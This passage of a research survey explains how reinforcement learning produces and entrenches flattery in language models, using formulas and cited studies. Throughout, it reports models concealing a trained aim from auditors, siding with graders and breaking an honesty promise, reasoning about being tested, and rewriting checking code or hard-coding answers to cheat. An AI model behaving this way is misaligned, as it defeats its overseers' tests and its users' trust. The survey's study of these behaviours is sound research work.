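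In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. Their model also exploited held-back biases, while models that only imitated high-scoring answers generalised less well. They found an internal feature that activated when the model exploited several unrelated biases, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The feature also responded to the documents about the biases, but it responds to ordinary technical text too, so it is only a rough sign of a common cause.

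These experiments show that a language model can learn to do whatever it has read that graders like. They are much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect, because the documents stated every bias outright and the 47 rewarded behaviours had little in common except that reward models supposedly approved of them. In ordinary training, flattery goes along with politeness, agreement and pleased users, so a model could learn it without any idea of a grader. The experiments also don't distinguish reward-seeking from the character account, since the training may have produced an Assistant who is the type to please graders.

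Marks and colleagues also showed how hard it is to identify such a motive from outside. They trained the model to conceal its aim, then asked four teams to investigate its odd behaviour. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the cause. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, identified fewer than 15 per cent of the related behaviours. That team could not rule out that the developers had trained each behaviour directly.

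### Changing what a model expects its grader to reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same motive in models that nobody had designed to have it. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

Telling a model what its grader prefers is a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve the message or recognise the trick. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into training documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described these preferences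 but did not show models acting on them.

The opposing preferences matter because a model that learns only that graders like a style may infer that users like it too. The researchers then measured how far the code followed the grader:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is how often the model used style $f$ when the documents said that the grader liked it and the other party did not, and $R_2$ is how often it did so when those preferences were reversed. A positive $\Delta_f$ means that the model tended to follow the grader's preference. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please.

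Averaged over 14 coding tests, the o3 versions sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a further test, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the task. The documents' description of the grader affected a late version's choice much more than an early one's. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if they said that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

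In terms of the animal experiments, the documents changed which action earned the food but not the food's value. The late version adjusted without any practice under the new rule, so its behaviour depended partly on the outcome it expected, as in Tolman's theory. If it had only been repeating reinforced responses, it would not have tracked the grader in this way. However, the result covers only programming tasks and unfinished models, and does not show that a released assistant flatters people to please a grader. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably by making honesty more prominent.

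Reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to do what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had already learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI counted how often o3 reasoned about scoring or monitoring that wasn't part of the task's scenario. Such reasoning became more common during capabilities training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples containing a remark that the model was undergoing such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no alignment tasks. The increase also appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly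 changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

The alignment training that followed reduced reasoning about oversight only slightly on an impossible coding task, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of samples. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it reduced such reasoning from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had begun to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

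Reviewers confirmed written reasoning of this kind in only about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's turns in everyday use, far too few to account for ordinary flattery. Unwritten reasoning could be more common. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

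Even when a model plainly mentions reward, its motive is uncertain. "Maximise the reward" might express an aim, be a loose way of saying "do well", or repeat something the model read about AI systems. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned more and more about what the task rewarded, but its rate of misconduct did not show a significant net change. *RL creates split personas* speculates that "the grader would want this" may be a convenient justification that training reinforced because it led to high-scoring actions.

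### How a reward for one personality spread

A verbal tic in ChatGPT shows that reward can affect behaviour well outside the setting where the developer applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led staff to check it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

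Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose at the time. This personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

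The system prompt explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Staff compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined.

This explains why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not why it mentioned them elsewhere. OpenAI applied the reward only when that prompt was present, but it found that use of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

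A language model uses the same weights in every situation, so an update made in one can change its answers in others. The formula for the best policy under RLHF would not predict this, because it treats each situation separately. According to the formula, a reward that applies only under Nerdy should leave answers in other situations as they were. Suppose instead that training raises the log-odds of the word "goblin" by 1.1 whether or not the Nerdy prompt is present, which roughly triples the frequency of a rare word. To use invented figures, goblins might go from 10 to 30 per 1,000 answers under Nerdy and from 0.1 to 0.3 elsewhere. The word's frequency would rise by the same factor everywhere, but it would still appear mostly in one personality.

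Reward-seeking explains this tic poorly, because a model pursuing a high score had reason to mention goblins only under the Nerdy prompt. The reinforced-response account fits better, provided the response was only loosely tied to the prompt. The character account also fits, because rewarding a playful mentor could have made the Assistant more whimsical in general. OpenAI found that the model overused other creature words too, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A rise in other kinds of whimsy without the Nerdy prompt would favour the character account, but OpenAI reported figures only for the creature words.

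### How later models inherit a behaviour

After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers because the personality's prompt was gone. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

The creature words probably reached GPT-5.5 through its training data. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for the model's supervised fine-tuning and found many that contained the words. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. Once a reward has made a word more common in those answers, the next round of fine-tuning teaches the word by imitation, even without the original reward. OpenAI had also begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected the new model directly. The company did not report a comparison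 that would separate the two effects.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. It also added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins when GPT-5.5 runs in Codex, its coding agent. Users who want the creature references can start Codex without that instruction, using a command OpenAI published.

Explanation (d), that reward never produced the behaviour, is harder to establish when a model can inherit behaviour from an earlier one. A reward given to an earlier model put goblins in GPT-5.5's training data, so a researcher who found them straight after supervised fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that reward had nothing to do with them. The flattery that Yang and colleagues found after fine-tuning may also have come from a reward given to an earlier model.

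*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the controlled comparison that the goblin case lacks. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target such as 57. The model writes its answer in one file, and a program in a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by rewriting the checking program to accept any answer.

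When the researchers trained eight small models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B was not one of them. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, of which about 1.2 per cent, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B still hardly cheated at first, but the same reinforcement learning then brought it to cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the rate stayed near zero throughout.

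This fits the amplification formula, since a few examples gave cheating a small starting probability and reward then increased it. But the effect varied between models, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning.

Cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible checks, the share that were cheats rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The model also used a new method, writing the expected answers into its code instead of rewriting the checking program. It had therefore learned something broader than one trick, which favours reward-seeking or a change of character over a narrow reinforced response. A language model identified the cheats, and its judgements agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

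Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that this kind of inheritance could make present behaviour last far into the future. Companies fine-tune new models on large amounts of text written by older ones. They select this text mainly because it solves problems, but it can also pass on attitudes. In experiments Forethought cites, a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. New models also learn from what people write online about ChatGPT or Claude.

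Companies and customers can preserve a behaviour too. A developer that changes the rules for a model must get its legal, technical and safety teams to agree again, and it risks unforeseen problems. Users grow attached to a model's manner, as OpenAI found when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o, and other companies build software that relies on how a model behaves. These pressures can keep flattery in a product even when the developer knows how to train it away.

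Forethought does not measure how strong any of these forces are. It expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to change, because developers can write training data against them. It expects abstract attitudes to be harder. Mentions of goblins are in the easy group because a word search finds them, whereas finding excessive praise requires judging whether each plan deserved it.

### When a behaviour stays in its training context

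Behaviour learned from reward does not always spread to new conditions. Khalifa and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer describes or requests an unwanted behaviour during training and then leaves that text out in deployment. They added a note to each puzzle saying that the model could rewrite the checking program to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time with the note and almost never without it.

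This is nearly the opposite of the goblin result, where the words increased with and without the prompt. The results may conflict partly because the researchers measured the change differently. OpenAI reported a proportional increase in a rare word, while Khalifa and colleagues reported how often cheating occurred. If cheating without the note had risen from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, it would have tripled, as in the invented goblin example, but there would still be almost none.

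The starting rate of cheating also matters, because a note that already makes cheating likely leaves less for training to change. Suppose the model cheats half the time with the note before training, and 99 per cent of the time after it. That is an increase of 4.6 in log-odds. If the whole increase carried over to prompts without the note, a starting rate of 0.1 per cent would rise to about 9 per cent. Training the model without the note to raise cheating from 0.1 to 99 per cent would take an increase of 11.5.

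Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain that inoculation works by changing what the behaviour implies about the Assistant. A child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully. Similarly, a model that writes insecure code on request is following instructions, and researchers found that training on such requests did not make it malicious in general. The Nerdy prompt, by contrast, called for playful language without mentioning creatures, so a model that kept bringing up goblins could seem fond of them.

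The reinforced-responses account can also explain the result, if the note became the cue for cheating. *RL creates split personas* proposes a version of this account that combines cues with characters. In this version, rewarding misconduct in one setting produces a general update towards misconduct everywhere and a conditional update towards misconduct in similar settings. Training on other tasks then cancels much of the general update but leaves the conditional one in place. The essay presents no new experiments, and it acknowledges that its theory does not explain why models talk more about graders as training continues.

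In the puzzle experiment, inoculation caused Qwen2.5-7B to solve fewer puzzles honestly early in training, and the model only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better, and the model then solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Deducting reward for detected cheating also let honest solving keep improving, and the largest deduction cut cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 per cent. Both remedies require the developer to recognise the fault, which is much harder with unearned praise than with something as easy to spot as an edited file.

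A developer whose raters favour praise could try inoculation by adding a line to the training requests saying that the user wants only encouragement. If it worked as it did for the puzzles, the model would learn to flatter on request and stay frank otherwise. The model would also be harder to test. The puzzle models cheated nearly every time the note appeared, but a test that left out the note would find almost no cheating.

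## Why a firmly learned policy changes slowly when the reward changes

Suppose the developer corrects the reward so that a frank verdict on a weak business plan scores higher than praise. The model may still praise weak plans through a great deal of further training. This is explanation (c), slow unlearning. A policy that changes much more slowly than its reward is *sticky*. Reinforcement learning can make a policy sticky even when the new reward is correct, because it updates the model based on the answers the model gives, and a firmly trained model hardly ever gives the alternative.

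### A choice between two answers

Consider a model that either praises a weak plan or gives a frank verdict. A single number $\theta$, the log-odds of praise, sets its policy:

$$\pi = \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

A $\theta$ of 0 means even odds, 2.2 means 90 per cent praise and 6.9 means 99.9 per cent. Under the corrected reward, praise earns 0 and frankness earns 1, so the average reward is $1-\pi$. Policy-gradient training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises this average, by an amount proportional to the slope

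$$\frac{d(1-\pi)}{d\theta} = -\pi(1-\pi)$$

The size of the slope is 0.25 when the model is equally likely to praise or be frank, 0.09 when it praises 90 per cent of the time, and only about 0.001 when it praises 99.9 per cent of the time. In the last case, the model is frank and earns the higher reward once in 1,000 attempts, so on average it learns very little from each attempt.

With a learning rate of $\alpha$ and small steps, the time needed to bring praise down to even odds is

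$$T_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\theta}\frac{du}{\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))} = \frac{2\theta + 2\sinh\theta}{\alpha}$$

where $\sinh\theta = (e^{\theta}-e^{-\theta})/2$ grows exponentially.

The developer could instead have the model imitate written examples of frank verdicts, as in supervised fine-tuning. Imitation raises $\ln(1-\pi)$, whose slope is $-\pi$. That slope is close to −1 when the model nearly always praises, so the updates are largest when the model is most wrong. The time to even odds is then

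$$T_{\text{imitation}} = \frac{\theta + 1 - e^{-\theta}}{\alpha}$$

| Praise at the start | Time to even odds, reward | Time to even odds, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13/α | 3/α |
| 99% | 108/α | 6/α |
| 99.9% | 1,013/α | 8/α |
| 99.99% | 10,017/α | 10/α |

Each extra nine in a model's starting rate of praise (99.99 per cent instead of 99.9, for example) multiplies the number of updates needed to change the behaviour by roughly ten under reward, but adds only about 2.3/α updates under imitation, where α is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, a model that starts at 99.9 per cent praise needs about 10,000 average updates under reward, or 79 under imitation.

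Progress under reward is also very uneven. As the rate of praise falls from 99.9 per cent to 50 per cent, almost 90 per cent of the time is spent reaching 99 per cent. A developer who reads 50 answers at each stage would probably see no change for most of the run, and then a rapid one.

The same formula gives how long the old reward took to build the behaviour. Starting from even odds, a reward of 1 for praise takes 13/α to produce 90 per cent praise and 1,013/α to produce 99.9 per cent. If the new reward gap is as large as the old one, unlearning takes as long as learning did. With policy-gradient updates, any further training on the old reward therefore delays the reversal, an overtraining effect that the simple stored-value learner lacked. Doubling the new reward gap would halve the delay.

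### A middling answer can hold up the best one

With more than two answers, the delay can be longer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that store a separate score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities. Training changes an action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. The paper proves that the policy always reaches the best action eventually, and that its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. But the guarantee becomes very weak if the best action's probability is ever very small.

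They illustrated this with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy initially chose these actions with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 per cent, it came close to the best action within 100 updates. When the initial probabilities were 1, 5 and 94 per cent, it took more than 7,000 updates to move away from a worse action.

In the business-plan example, the best action might be a frank verdict, the second-best a polite evasion and the worst gushing praise. From the second starting point, the first update raises the score for evasion more than four times as much as the score for frankness, because evasion is five times as common and almost as well rewarded. Training soon replaces gushing praise with evasion and then almost stalls. The developer would see the worst behaviour disappear and the reward rise close to its maximum, while frank verdicts remained rare.

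Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call such near-certain policies "sticky" corners and explain what makes them harder to escape. Very bad answers pull the average reward below that of the middling answer, so the middling answer counts as better than average and training reinforces it further. The choice between praise and frankness has no third answer to cause this, so the times in the table describe a mild case. For problems with a series of decisions, the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that the worst-case time can be exponential or longer.

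Mei and Osband also propose a remedy that weights each update by how good and how surprising the action was, so rare bad actions have almost no effect. This method escaped from the same bad starting point much faster. The proof covers policies that store separate scores for each situation. When situations share parameters, as they do in a language model, the method can fail, and they give an example. However, a small neural network trained on images of digits recovered faster with the method than without it.

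Imitation is a simpler way to avoid this problem. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) tested an update that trains the policy to copy the action with the highest estimated value, and found that it did not have this problem. But the learner needs an estimate of which action is best, just as a developer who uses imitation needs someone to write the frank verdicts.

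### When no sample contains the alternative

The times in the table are based on the exact average update, but in practice training has to estimate it from a limited number of answers. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to the same request and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

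If a model praises 99.9 per cent of the time, only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight responses will contain at least one frank verdict, since $1-0.999^8 \approx 0.008$. At 90 per cent praise, 57 per cent will. Many versions of GRPO divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which makes a lone frank verdict in a group of eight count about three times as much. But at 99.9 per cent praise, about 99 per cent of groups contain no frank verdict for this to amplify.

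Most developers also use an optimiser called Adam, which enlarges updates that are small overall. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) explains that this doesn't solve the problem, because Adam rescales the update from the whole batch. A request whose answers all score alike still contributes almost nothing compared with the other requests. A run that mixes business plans with mathematics problems could therefore improve the model's mathematics without changing its flattery.

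Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated how much signal a group provides. If each of $g$ answers has a chance $p$ of earning the reward, the expected variance of rewards within the group is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

which contains the same product as the policy gradient. With groups of eight, more than half of the groups have identical rewards once $p$ falls below 8.3 per cent. For the business-plan model, that happens when it praises more than about 92 per cent of the time.

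Aphale and Liu then looked for the effect in programming models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on example solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. More fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. But it lowered the best score reached during reinforcement learning, measured as the chance of solving a problem within ten attempts, from 80.6 to 48.1 per cent.

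The variance formula explains only part of this result. The most heavily fine-tuned version started with the highest success rate, so its groups should have provided the most signal. In one run, its success rate then fell to 2 per cent, when only about 15 per cent of groups would contain a success. The formula explains why it is hard to recover from such a low rate, but not why the rate fell. The damage was also smaller in a fuller test after training, where the five versions scored between 55 and 64 per cent, all lower than before reinforcement learning. A second model, with 6.7 billion parameters, began with success rates of 35 to 41 per cent and improved slightly regardless of how long it had been fine-tuned.

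### How reinforcement learning uses up variety

A model can start reinforcement learning with varied answers and lose the variety along the way. The usual measure is *entropy*:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across its possible answers. For a choice between two answers, it is 0.69 at even odds, 0.33 when one answer has 90 per cent of the probability and 0.008 when one has 99.9 per cent. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. The paper describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers become more common, so the model tries fewer alternatives and the answers it already prefers become more likely still.

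Researchers have not settled on one cause. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including a side effect of the limits training algorithms place on each update and biases from the model's architecture. Its own explanation is that random errors build up over a long training run and distort the distribution that training aims for.

A fall in entropy can be harmless, because a model that has learned the right answer should give it consistently. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained agents for long research tasks, therefore counted a collapse only when entropy kept falling while reward had stopped rising. The researchers then resumed training from the last version saved before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the policy varied.

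For the business-plan model, the bonus is much better at preventing stickiness than at curing it. If the bonus has weight $\tau$, the slope becomes

$$-(1+\tau\theta)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

With $\tau = 0.2$ and 99.9 per cent praise, the entropy bonus makes the update about 2.4 times as large, but it is still tiny. If the bonus had been applied during the original training, with a reward gap of 1, praise would never have risen above 99.3 per cent. Even without a bonus during the reversal, reaching even odds from 99.3 per cent takes about 158/α, compared with 1,013/α from 99.9 per cent. This may be why going back to an earlier version is a useful part of the *Long-MDR* remedy. Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus speeds up convergence in general, though the policy then settles on a mixture of answers instead of only the best one.

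### The pull of a reference policy

The usual penalty in preference training for leaving a reference policy is a second source of stickiness. By the amplification formula, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of frankness by $e^{\beta\Delta r}$, where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for frankness and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If the reference favours praise by 999 to 1, frankness becomes the more likely answer only when

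$$\beta\,\Delta r > \ln 999 \approx 6.9$$

With a reward gap of 1, the trained model still praises 99.7 per cent of weak plans at $\beta = 1$, 98 per cent at $\beta = 3$ and 48 per cent at $\beta = 7$.

Small gradients slow training, but the penalty for diverging from the reference model determines which policy training converges to. Once the policy reaches the optimum under that penalty, further training with the same reward, penalty and reference won't change it. To move it further, the developer can weaken the penalty, increase the reward gap, or replace the reference with the newly trained model and start another round. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward gap of 1, each complete round divides the odds of praise by 2.7, so it takes seven rounds to bring odds of 999 to 1 below even.

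The choice of reference can also help the developer. Suppose the SFT model praised 60 per cent of weak plans and later reward training raised this to 99.9 per cent. If the developer keeps the SFT model as the reference, the penalty pulls the policy back towards 60 per cent. Adding a reward of 1 for frankness at $\beta = 1$ lowers the optimal rate of praise to 36 per cent.

A very firm reference policy hinders training in other kinds of reinforcement learning too. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) used reference policies whose average action achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance, and varied how widely their actions spread around that average. As the spread narrowed, training became unstable, and learning slowed or stopped. Aphale and Liu similarly found that adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy did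 not rescue their most heavily fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model.

### Learners that remember the old reward

A policy can also change slowly because its training still includes evidence from before the reward changed. *Alignment by Socialization*, by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, tested this by moving simple learners between two environments. In each generation, a learner met one of 144 situations and had to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment that stood for human judgement never rewarded the task in 60 of the situations, while the sandbox rewarded it every time.

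One learner simply kept a tally, for each situation, of which action the environment had rewarded, and divided its choices according to that tally. The others included neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, which are tiny compared with language models. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, while others learned by reinforcement from their own choices. The researchers trained both kinds with and without *replay*, which means repeated training on examples from the learner's whole history.

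In one experiment, the learners spent 2,000 generations in the sandbox and then 20,000 in the human environment. At the end, the counting learner and the prediction network with replay still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time in situations where the human environment had never rewarded breaking it. The prediction network without replay fell below 10 per cent within about 30 generations.

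The counting learner's result follows from its tally. By the end, it had met each situation about 14 times in the sandbox and 139 times in the human environment. It starts with one imaginary observation on each side, so its chance of breaking the rule is

$$\frac{1+14}{2+14+139} \approx 0.097$$

Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take more than 200,000 generations in the human environment, over 100 times as long as the learner spent in the sandbox.

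Memory protected good behaviour in the same way when the researchers reversed the order. After 20,000 generations in the human environment and 3,000 in the sandbox, the counting learner broke the rule 13 per cent of the time and the prediction network with replay 12 per cent. Without replay, the prediction network broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four sandbox visits to each situation. The network with replay was also harder to reverse after longer training in the human environment. Making that training a hundred times longer raised the number of sandbox visits needed to bring the network to even odds of breaking the rule from 15 to 1,197, while without replay the number stayed at 1.

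An early exception doesn't mean that a learner's general tendency has changed. After 100 lessons in the rule, the counting learner needs 100 contrary lessons before it breaks the rule half the time, but an observer who checks one choice per lesson will probably see a violation within the first 12 contrary lessons. Similarly, a few frank verdicts early in retraining would be weak evidence that flattery was nearly gone.

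The model with 99.9 per cent praise changes slowly because its updates are small. These learners can make larger updates, but the old examples counteract the new ones. The short imitation times in the earlier table assume that every example shows a frank verdict. If a developer adds frank examples to a dataset but leaves many flattering ones in place, the model learns to produce a mixture of the two.

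Results from the networks without replay offer some support for the contrast between reward and imitation. On the researchers' fitted measure, the network that learned by reinforcement took about 5.5 visits per situation to respond to the sandbox, while the one that learned by prediction took about 1. Both were fast compared with the learners that had replay. Brennan, Lo and Zhao say that their results do not show that language models work this way.

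### How far large models fit the pattern

Unlike the two-answer model, a language model uses the same weights across situations. Suppose an assistant praises 99.9 per cent of weak business plans but only 80 per cent of weak poems, and that any update lowers the log-odds of praise equally for both. Training on poems alone would then reduce the praise rate for weak business plans to 50 per cent in about 267/α, roughly a quarter of the time needed when training on business plans alone. The arithmetic therefore overstates how slowly the behaviour changes if frankness learned on one kind of request carries over easily to others.

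The average rate of sycophancy does not show how hard it is to change. An assistant that praises 90 per cent of weak plans might praise each plan 90 per cent of the time, or it might almost always praise nine plans in ten and hardly ever praise the tenth. In the second case, reward training could take nearly 80 times as long as in the first to reduce praise to 50 per cent on the plans the assistant almost always praises. A developer would need to sample many answers to each plan to tell the two cases apart.

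How quickly a behaviour changes may depend on how much data the model learned it from, as well as on its present probability. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have an "elasticity" that pulls them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data. When the model is trained on new data, its compression of each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as the weaker of two connected springs stretches more. There is far more pretraining data than alignment data, so further training should damage alignment first. In their experiments with models of several types and sizes, the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

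If a small amount of preference training has made flattery nearly certain, the policy-gradient arithmetic implies that reward will take a long time to remove it, whereas Ji and colleagues' account implies that it should be easy to remove. Their theorem, however, describes a model trained on the old and new data together, which resembles a learner with full replay. Fine-tuning normally uses only the new data, so the theorem doesn't establish that pretraining still influences the model as strongly afterwards. A quick change also doesn't show whether the old behaviour could return.

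Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that some examples cause more of this reversion than others. They fine-tuned two released models on sets of 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the update each example produced. Examples that produced the largest updates moved the models closer to their pretrained versions than examples that produced moderate ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers rose from 2.1 per cent to 18.4 per cent after training on the large-update examples, and to 5.8 per cent after training on the moderate ones. The direction of the updates gave weaker support for elasticity, with effect sizes between 0.18 and 0.41 in the final layers and no effect in the middle layers.

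Their result suggests that correcting flattery by imitation can damage a model's other behaviour. Imitation is quick because an example that contradicts the model's policy produces a large update, and in these experiments large updates did the most damage. But many of the examples that caused damage had very short answers, whereas the models normally write long ones, so frank verdicts of ordinary length might do less harm.

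*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining can make a model adapt less well, especially when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining. The paper also describes such models as increasingly fragile when their weights change. A fragile model may change readily and lose useful abilities in the process, so these findings are not evidence of stickiness, the tendency to keep old behaviour.

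*Plasticity loss*, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new, is closer to stickiness. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds signs of it in models built like GPT, even when the mixture of languages in training stayed constant, but notes that few studies have examined large models. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that too much supervised fine-tuning leaves a model overconfident about its next word and harder for reinforcement learning to reshape. The paper's method for restoring plasticity improved later learning on mathematics and agent tasks, so the loss is at least partly reversible.

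Earlier reward training can even make later learning faster. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz trained eight pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which the model chose A or B twice. In each pair, one copy earned rewards for a particular sequence of choices, while the other received the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it chose. Both then learned a new version of the game with different symbols. The copy that had controlled its rewards improved more in every pair, by an average of 4 percentage points of the maximum reward.

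The two copies had practised different answers, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both trained on the same fixed answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy again learned a new task faster, by 8.7 points of probability across 16 pairs. In the first experiment, copies whose rewards did not depend on their answers learned about as fast as copies with no reward training, so the gap seems to come more from the benefit of controlling rewards than from harm caused by lacking that control.

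This is evidence against the idea that reward training always makes a model rigid, but it is weaker evidence about unlearning the rewarded answer itself. In the closest test, the copies had to learn the reverse of the rewarded sequence. Across eight further starting models, the advantage was only 0.6 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Every copy had also practised the reversed sequence in a separate game, which makes the result harder to interpret. The models were small, Schulz trained only part of their weights, and the first phase lasted just 64 updates, far too few to resemble a long commercial training run.

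In the first experiment, the copies with control started behind their twins on two of the four target sequences but had overtaken them by the fourth update. A developer choosing between two equally flattering versions of an assistant could therefore briefly train both on the corrected reward and continue with the one that responds faster.

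## Correcting a model in conversation while its weights stay fixed

Reward training may need thousands of updates to make a firmly trained model frank about weak business plans. A user who writes "I want blunt criticism" can sometimes get a frank verdict at once. The sentence changes only the situation $x$, which has several parts:

$$x = (\text{system prompt},\ \text{stored memories},\ \text{earlier turns},\ \text{current request})$$

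A released model conditions each reply on all the text it has received, but it usually learns nothing from the conversation. Suppose a model praises 99.9 per cent of weak plans, and one user writes a sentence that lowers the log-odds of praise by 7. The model then praises about 48 per cent of that user's weak plans, but it still praises 99.9 per cent of those from the next user, who doesn't write the sentence.

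Some products store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so a correction can outlast one conversation, but only for that user. An operator (a company that builds a product on a model) can apply a correction for all its users by putting it in the system prompt. OpenAI did this to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex. It also changed GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 before withdrawing the flattering version of the model.

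Telling a model that conditions have changed also tests how flexible its behaviour is. A user can name the behaviour they want, as in "I want blunt criticism", or state only a consequence, as in "A wrong answer could do serious harm here", which leaves the model to infer that it should guess less. Recent experiments suggest that models are much better at following a named behaviour than at adjusting to a stated consequence.

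### Asking for frankness

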